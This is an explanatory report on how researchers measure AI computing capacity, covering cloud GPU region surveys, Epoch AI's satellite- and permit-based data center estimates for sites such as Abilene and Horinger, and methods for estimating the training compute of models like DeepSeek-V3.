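Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), used providers' websites and customer interfaces to survey every region run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. They looked for five Nvidia GPU models and left out other chips, including TPUs. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered at least one of these models, and those regions were in only 30 countries.

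| Regions offering | United States | Mainland China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five GPUs | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| V100 (2017) | 17 | 19 | 45 |
| A100 (2020) | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| H100 (2023) | 8 | 0 | 1 |

China had the most regions with GPUs, but the newest chips were mostly in the United States. The researchers partly attributed this to American export controls, but the controls don't explain why most other countries also had mainly older chips.

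The survey counts regions regardless of size, so a region with 100 H100s counts the same as one with 100,000. None of the ten experts interviewed for the survey, including three from hyperscalers, could or would say how many GPUs a region had. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given GPU than regions elsewhere, so the region counts probably understate the American lead.

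The survey also found no region that offered the A800 or H800, the versions Nvidia had designed for China. Yet Pilz and colleagues estimate from press reports that Chinese companies bought at least 200,000 of them in 2023. Some may have arrived after the October survey, and others probably went into companies' own clusters, but the map missed a large group of chips that China had imported legally. TIME reported that the researchers consider their map a good proxy for the wider distribution of advanced chips. It seems reliable for the chips customers could rent, but much less so for a country's total stock.

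*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a larger 2025 survey by the same three researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, covered nine providers with about 70% of the global market. It added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. The United States had 26 of these, China 22 and the European Union 27.

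The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* also sorts the same 132 regions by the provider's nationality, with 87 belonging to American companies, 39 to Chinese companies and six to European ones. The American share of regions is therefore 20% by location and 66% by provider, but neither figure measures the share of chips. Similarly, the fall in China's count from 27 to 22 does not show that it has fewer chips, because a provider could close a small region and add many more chips to a large one.

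### The OECD's version

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to turn this method into a regular statistic. Its 2023 report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* warned that no country had data on its own AI computing capacity. Two years later, the OECD published a method for counting cloud regions, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its five authors include all three researchers behind the surveys above, and its pilot results come from the October 2023 survey, so the OECD's map can't serve as an independent check on theirs.

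In the pilot, 13 OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for both training and running advanced models. Another four had chips suitable only for running them, and the remaining members had none. A country with none could still have had a government supercomputer or a large private cluster.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives several reasons for leaving out private and government clusters. Small companies, universities and public agencies can all use the public cloud, which also plays a central role in generative AI. Public cloud providers also disclose more, while private and government clusters often have no public data. These are good reasons in a study of what local businesses can rent, but the omission is serious in a measure of national capacity. Lehdonvirta and colleagues class Meta's clusters as private, so a map of only the public cloud would miss a company that owned about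 12% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The OECD has since automated the survey. Its *AI compute* describes software that queries each provider's catalog and records the chips in every "availability zone", a subdivision of a region that may contain one or more data centers. The OECD places each zone in a tier according to its most capable chip. The top tier includes both the A100 from 2020 and the much faster B300. The automated survey covers seven providers so far, and Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave are due to be added.

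Zones are smaller than regions, but the number of zones still doesn't show how many chips a country has. A provider that divided the same chips among three zones instead of one would add two zones to its country's count. The OECD acknowledges that its data show availability, not quantity, and hopes to add estimates of energy use and data center capacity.

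## What do satellite images, permits and power records reveal?

A data center that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, even if the company keeps its chip orders secret. Large AI data centers need rows of cooling machines, backup generators and a powerful grid connection. Most of this equipment is visible from above, and in many places the owner also needs permits that anyone can read. In November 2025, Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centers based on such evidence. It now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

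### Finding a site

Most investigations start with a lead from a news report, a company announcement or another organization's list. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where Amazon was reportedly building data centers. The researchers searched satellite images of the county, found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

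From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI distinguishes them by looking for three things together:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China often has a building over it.

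Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and sharp enough to show when a company cleared a data center site and roofed the buildings. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

Permits add details that a photograph can't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the generators' number and capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, and in those cases their total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than they would need to run at peak. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

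A 404 Media article about the project notes that local governments differ in what they publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that imagery should provide an independent check on permits and company publications, and could later help verify international AI agreements. The Federation's article isn't an outside assessment of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

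### From fans to megawatts

Computing equipment turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the cooling system limits how much of it can run. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

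total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power or energy use divided by that of its IT equipment. Peak PUE compares the facility's total power capacity with its IT power capacity, whereas companies usually publish an average based on energy use. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

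A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit separately states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

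144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, both measure cooling, and converting cooling to IT power adds uncertainty. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead could be from 1 to 1.2, so the building's IT power could be from about 175 to 210 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI uses another formula:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

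Chip power is the maximum power one chip draws on its own. Server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips. It then converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), using 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the H100's peak 8-bit speed.

Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is a good test because there is an unusual amount of evidence about it. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's power. Some report power directly, while others require calculating it from the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates of total facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

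At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 147 MW building has 105 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts for each Blackwell in a GB200 system already includes both overheads, which together amount to a factor of about 1.74. The chip alone therefore accounts for about 1,200 watts, and the server overhead is about 1.53:

105,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 50,200 chips

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 50,000 chips, 103 MW of IT power and 127,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the first building. At 2.53 H100e per chip, 50,000 chips also come to about 127,000 H100e.

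This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it might seem, because Crusoe, which built the site, had published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs, and the 103 MW matches Crusoe's figure. The calculation mainly shows that the company's numbers are consistent with each other and with the equipment outside. Without Crusoe's figures, the answer would be much less certain. The six power estimates alone would give a range of about 47,000 to 65,000 chips per building, and a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise the central estimate to about 58,500.

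### Deciding when a building is running

A finished building may still be waiting for its chips. Epoch AI had to date the start of operations at Abilene from several kinds of evidence:

| Buildings | Estimated to be operational by | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Satellite image; Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live |
| 2 | December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
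| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | Images showing finished buildings; an Oracle post about operating capacity |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | Oracle's statement that it had delivered six of the eight buildings |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | Time that building 3 took from a similar stage |

Crusoe's first phase consisted of buildings 1 and 2. A satellite image from September 2025 showed cars neatly parked by building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still around building 2, so Epoch AI counted only one building as fully operational. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says Crusoe finished both in 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured. By Epoch AI's dates, the second building took about 15 months.

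Relying on satellite images alone can also lead researchers to date a building's operation too early. In March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete. A month later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operating at the site, which is about what the first two buildings provide.

Epoch AI's current total for the Abilene site, 1.02 million H100e, includes about 255,000 in buildings 7 and 8, although no company has confirmed that those buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, which requires seven buildings at 147 MW each. Oracle had delivered only six by September 10, so the forecast was at least two months too early. Based on Epoch AI's latest estimate, it was about four months too early.

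Images can be more useful when a company exaggerates. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that after Musk announced the site had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI published an image suggesting that it had only 350 MW of cooling. At 2,090 watts per chip, that much cooling would support at most about 167,000 Blackwells, far fewer than the 550,000 xAI planned. The site later grew, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW in August 2026.

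Analysts can count the same equipment and still estimate different numbers of chips. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 Blackwell chips. At Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per chip, 200 MW would support at most about 96,000.

### How large are the errors?

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exact in both. In other cases it compared its predictions with less direct figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those figures.

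These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it after comparing it with the same reference data. The largest error was originally bigger. Additional analysis suggests that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that range is about 360 to 700 MW.

The model's estimates can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. That was obviously unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that produced a plausible number would be harder to catch.

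The model can't measure some buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard data centers are built this way but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence for them. This limitation is serious because Amazon owns the site with the most IT power in the database, New Carlisle in Indiana, at 1,037 MW. The overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips also began with two Amazon sites. Epoch AI expects the fanless design to become less common as chips use more power in the same space.

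When researchers add up many sites, some errors cancel out, but an error in an assumption used for every site does not. For example, if the true IT overhead were 1.25 instead of 1.14, every chip count calculated from IT power would be almost 10% too high.

### What grid records add

Utilities and grid operators also have records of how much power data center developers have requested. A large site usually has to apply for a connection and wait in a queue while engineers study whether the grid can supply it. Some of these records become public. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported new requests for power in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that many came from large data centers. Such records are useful for finding sites, but they can greatly overstate how much companies will build because requesting power costs much less than using it.

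Duplicate requests are one reason that the total power requested from utilities exceeds what developers plan to use. Suppose a developer needs 500 MW and applies to utilities in three states, planning to build wherever it can connect first. Each record is accurate, but together they add up to 1.5 GW for a 500 MW project. To correct the total, a researcher would have to know that all three requests came from the same developer, which is hard if utilities withhold customers' names or the developer applies through subsidiaries. Other requests are speculative, from developers who have no customer or financing yet.

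Even a well-documented power request can be far from becoming a working data center. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for a site in Arizona. That is nearly a third of the total facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, which is 19.6 GW. When the article appeared in November 2026, the county had not yet voted on the project, and the state's attorney general had asked it to delay. SpaceX cited $3.6 billion in grid upgrades.

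Epoch AI includes a planned data center only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed. This excludes most speculative projects, but companies can still change their plans. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

Grid records can also leave out power because some data centers generate their own. Cleanview reports that Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of generation, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. Gas turbines need air quality permits, so their capacity may be public even if the utility has no record of it, but a researcher who searches only the data center's state can miss the permits. SemiAnalysis saw neither a substation nor turbines on the site in its 2025 image of Colossus 2. According to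 Epoch AI, xAI had put the turbines just across the border from Tennessee, in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster.

Researchers can't simply add the capacity of a site's turbines to that of its grid connection, since the turbines may only be there to supply power until the connection is ready. Abilene has a 200 MW substation, which was later expanded, and a newer 1 GW substation. Together they roughly match the 1,176 MW that eight buildings need at 147 MW each. Adding the gas turbines would overstate how much power the site can use.

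Actual electricity use would be better evidence than a request, but it still wouldn't reveal the capacity directly. Epoch AI says these data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that averages 700 MW could therefore have a capacity of 875 to about 1,170 MW.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Outside the United States, researchers often have fewer permits and company statements to work with. Epoch AI's most detailed Chinese example is a Huawei campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes it as one of China's largest data centers by AI computing capacity and estimates that it could have up to 286 MW of IT power for AI.

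Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus with three zones, only two of which have enough cooling to suggest AI work. To tell which buildings were operating, Epoch AI looked for colored smudges on the cooling fans. These appear because a satellite camera can record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each color. Epoch AI also looked for water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. It concludes that three buildings were running by August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100e, and expects a fourth building to bring the total to 216 MW in December.

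The difference between 216 and 286 MW comes from an assumption about empty racks. According to local reports, about 76% of racks in the wider Horinger development area are occupied, and Epoch AI applies that figure to Huawei's buildings (286 × 0.76 ≈ 217). Satellite images can't show whether Huawei's own racks are equally full. If the three operating buildings had no empty racks, they would hold about 107,000 H100e.

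Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two checks on the 286 MW figure. The estimate from the substation was 304 MW, and the one from the backup generators was 230 MW. Both are reasonably close, and the generator estimate may be lower because Huawei doesn't back up the whole site.

The type of chip matters more than these differences. Epoch AI estimates that the operating buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. It bases this mix on estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay before the chips are in use. Analysts disagree about those sales, so the mix is uncertain. If the same 113,000 chips were split evenly between the two models, as in Bernstein's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, they would provide only about 63,000 H100e.

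Nvidia's newer chips also provide far more computing capacity per megawatt. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt and Abilene about 1,240, a ratio of 2.6. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 2.3 for two specific systems. Someone who measured Horinger's 170 MW correctly but assumed it ran Blackwells instead of Ascends could therefore estimate its capacity at about 206,000 H100e, which is 2.5 times too high.

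Even so, the study's main comparison is convincing. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2. If Horinger's figure were 1.4 times too low and Colossus 2's 1.4 times too high, the share would still be only about 14%.

The Horinger site is a weaker guide to China as a whole, because most of the country's AI computing power is elsewhere. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second) of AI computing power, or about 17% of China's total. Trivium says this is about the size of Colossus 1, which is consistent with the figure being for 16-bit arithmetic. Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal about 80 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 5% of the implied national total.

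Other Chinese sites may be harder to measure. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes one in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, where liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a water loop. The site therefore doesn't need a conventional central chiller plant, so a model trained on familiar cooling equipment might not work there.

Researchers could also misjudge Ulanqab's electricity demand from its power supply. The first two phases of the campus should need 240 MW, and Envision, the company building it, has 420 MW of wind farms to supply over 60% of their electricity. Wind turbines rarely run at full capacity, so treating their rated power as the demand of these two phases would overstate it by 75%. The article doesn't name the two internet companies that the campus will serve.

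### What Epoch AI's datasets can confirm about one another

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data center uses, it infers them from its own estimates of what the owner had bought, assuming that chips take a quarter to go from sale to use. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it would assume a mix of two recent TPU models. The ownership estimates depend partly on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales.

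An error can therefore spread through all three datasets. If Epoch AI thought Google had switched to newer TPUs earlier than it did, its figures for TPU sales, Google's total computing power and individual Google sites could all be too high. Agreement among the figures would then not be evidence that any of them was right.

Some of Epoch AI's chip ownership estimates draw on its data center analysis. Its figures for xAI's chips are based on that analysis, and Amazon's sites influence its estimate of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data to analyze sites. However, a researcher still can't use xAI's sites to check the estimate of xAI's chip total, because that estimate came from the sites.

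Power estimates based on cooling equipment are more independent, since they rely on evidence such as the number of fans on a roof rather than on Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. That works out to about 2.3-fold growth a year in power and 3.3-fold in computing power. The extra growth comes from chips that do more work per watt, so confidence in it depends on what Epoch AI knows or assumes about the chips inside.

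A site's computing power also isn't necessarily available for a single training run. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. The images can't show how companies divide a site. Colossus 2, for instance, serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI.

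### How much of the world the database covers

When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI said these held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered worldwide, a share it gave as about 15%. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated coverage of 44%. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

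The first and last figures aren't quite comparable, because the 15% is a share of delivered chips and the 45% is a share of chips in use. If a fifth of the delivered chips had not yet been installed in 2025, the first figure would have been about 19% of chips in use, so the increase is still very large. Unlike lists that depend on announcements, the database can also include sites that their owners haven't announced.

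Anywhere from 22% to 70% of the world's AI computing power may be at sites that Epoch AI's database doesn't include. The database mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so older ones are largely missing. It also prioritizes large sites, although many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

Coverage also differs greatly between countries. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the database more balanced, but most entries are still American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on the database, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86. Globaia attributes the low count to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources, and warns against treating it as evidence of where companies are building.

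## How much compute was used to train a given model?

A data center can train several models in a year or none, so its capacity doesn't show how much compute was used to train a given model. The European Union's AI Act depends on this figure, which some developers publish. When they don't, researchers estimate it from what the developer has disclosed about the model or the hardware, and the quality of the estimate depends on how much the developer has disclosed.

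### Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI's *AI Models* is a free database of models going back to 1950, which Epoch AI describes as the largest of its kind. *Inclusion*, also by Epoch AI, limits entry to models that learn from data, have actually been trained, and are reliably documented. Staff mark a model as notable if it set a record on a recognized benchmark, has over 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, was historically important, or was expensive to train. "Expensive" means at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

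Definitions differ somewhat across Epoch AI's pages. One still uses a threshold of 1,000 citations. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one of the top ten by training compute at its release, while *Records* defines it as one of the top five. Anyone who quotes a count of frontier models should check which definition it uses.

Epoch AI counts 3,731 models in the database, many with large gaps:

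| Information | Models that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

The 38% of models with a training compute figure includes those Epoch AI estimated itself, so the share whose developers reported a figure must be lower. The table also covers all models, not only notable ones. A separate field shows how Epoch AI obtained each figure, so users can pick out the ones developers reported.

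Each entry also has a confidence grade, which has represented a 90% interval since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines "Confident" as within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" as within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" as within a factor of about 31. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has an interval from 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly a thousandfold range. The "Confident" grade is also coarse, because it includes figures that developers reported directly, which may be accurate to within a few percent.

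### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. This "forward pass" produces a prediction.

Training then works backward from the error in that prediction. At each layer of the model, it calculates how to adjust the parameters and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six:

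training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published so much about it. It has a "mixture of experts" design, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters do any work, so they are the ones to count:

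6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure and well above the European threshold of 10^25.

The factor of six is an approximation. It leaves out part of "attention", the step in which the model compares a token with the others in the text, and which takes more work as the text gets longer. It also counts word embeddings, parameters that the model looks up instead of multiplying. DeepSeek's engineers published fuller counts for four models, assuming passages of 4,096 tokens (Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*):

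| Model | Active parameters | Rule of six, FLOP per token | Fuller count, FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 billion | 155 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 billion | 250 billion |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 432 billion | 394 billion |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 billion | 2,448 billion |

The rule comes within 20% for all four. For DeepSeek-V3, the fuller count gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% more than the rule.

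### Working back from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization. DeepSeek reports that the main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the chips would have done:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

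The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the rule of six is 35% of this, and the fuller count of 3.7 × 10^24 is 39%. Zhao and colleagues separately report a utilization of 38.94% and a cluster speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the training report almost exactly.

All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove they are correct. But a false figure for the tokens or the chip-hours would have needed several other false figures to match it. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model.

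If DeepSeek had disclosed only the chips and the hours, an outsider would have had to guess the utilization. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, which would give an estimate between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its guide also cites published figures outside that range, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that method doesn't require guessing the utilization.

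Numerical precision can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Applying 30% to 50% utilization to the H100's 8-bit peak would give 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with the upper end almost at the European threshold. This range is far above the true figure because DeepSeek achieved under 20% of that peak. Researchers also disagree about the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use an 8-bit speed for the H800 that is about a quarter lower than Epoch AI's figure for the H100, although they also write that the two chips have the same peak performance.

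### Estimating a closed model

Both formulas require inputs that are not public for the leading closed models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Developers often don't disclose the type of chip either. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to public reports, but neither company says which chips it used to train which model.

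Modest uncertainties about each input compound into a large uncertainty about the total. Suppose an outsider believes that a company trained a model on 50,000 to 100,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilization, but doesn't know whether it used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The lowest values give 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 1.0 × 10^27, about 13 times as much. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but outsiders often can't justify ranges this narrow. Epoch AI grades its estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports that give only a rough idea of the hardware and the training time.

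When even the hardware is unknown, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one of them, and Epoch AI checks the fit against results it held back.

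This method assumes that the closed model's developer gets about as much performance out of each FLOP as the developers in the sample. If the developer has found a better training method, the estimate will be too high. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only comparison models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. But outsiders can't adjust for improvements that a developer keeps secret.

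Compute is also harder to estimate from high scores, because the curve flattens near the top. On a curve where ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 73%, moving from 50% to 52% takes 20% more compute, but moving from 95% to 97% takes 3.4 times as much. A few badly written questions could therefore change an estimate near the top severalfold. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since they are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

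Spending offers another route. Denain and Wu convert training compute into dollars with a formula that also works in reverse:

training compute = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

If an H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and runs at 15% to 35% utilization, a training run that cost exactly $100 million could have used anywhere from 1.8 × 10^25 to 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The cost of a single run is rarely public. Companies more often disclose their total research and development spending, which also includes experiments before the final run.

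Estimates of training cost can span a wide range. Denain and Wu put the cost of training Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable partly because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. That is sensible evidence for a rough guess, but it can't show whether a particular model was unusually cheap to train.

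### Work that the formulas miss

Both formulas suit a model that learns from existing text in one long run. Modern training often includes other kinds of work.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, in addition to the six for training on it. If the developer keeps one of every four answers, each token used in training requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, and the rule of six accounts for less than half of them. An accurate count requires the number of tokens the model generated, including those the developer discarded.

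The hardware formula includes this work in principle, but utilization is lower and harder to guess. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The same number of chip-hours could therefore represent 20 times as much computation at 20% utilization as at 1%. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, since everything after the main training stage took only 124,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total. It matters much more for a model that gets most of its skill from reinforcement learning.

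Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Suppose a developer uses a model with 405 billion parameters to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. That takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on those tokens takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes nearly four times as much compute as training on it, but the rule of six counts only the training.

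Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, has the same effect. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from its R1 series of reasoning models, and the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP figure doesn't include the compute used to build R1. The stronger model can also belong to another company. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Records of MiniMax's chips wouldn't show how much compute Anthropic used to build those models.

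Developers also build new models on top of old ones, and at least 709 models in Epoch AI's database were made this way. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the new model's total. This makes sense for measuring all the compute that went into a model, but anyone who adds up the entries can count the base model's compute more than once. For example, if a developer uses 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model and 10^23 on each of five variants, it has used 3.8 × 10^24 in all, but the six totals add up to 2.0 × 10^25, about five times as much.

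### What developers disclose

Stanford researchers and their colleagues have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), judged 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. Nine of these concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the number and type of chips, and how long the work took. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

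The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behavior. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, which tied for last place with 14 points. The 2024 edition included only companies that had agreed to submit a report, while in 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies. Still, six companies that appeared in both editions lost points, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 37 for the French developer Mistral.

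AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, provides a more direct sign of decline. In 2024 it disclosed that training its flagship model took 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it gave no figure, although it still had one of the three highest scores. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, so a company that sells AI models to businesses can disclose extensively. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

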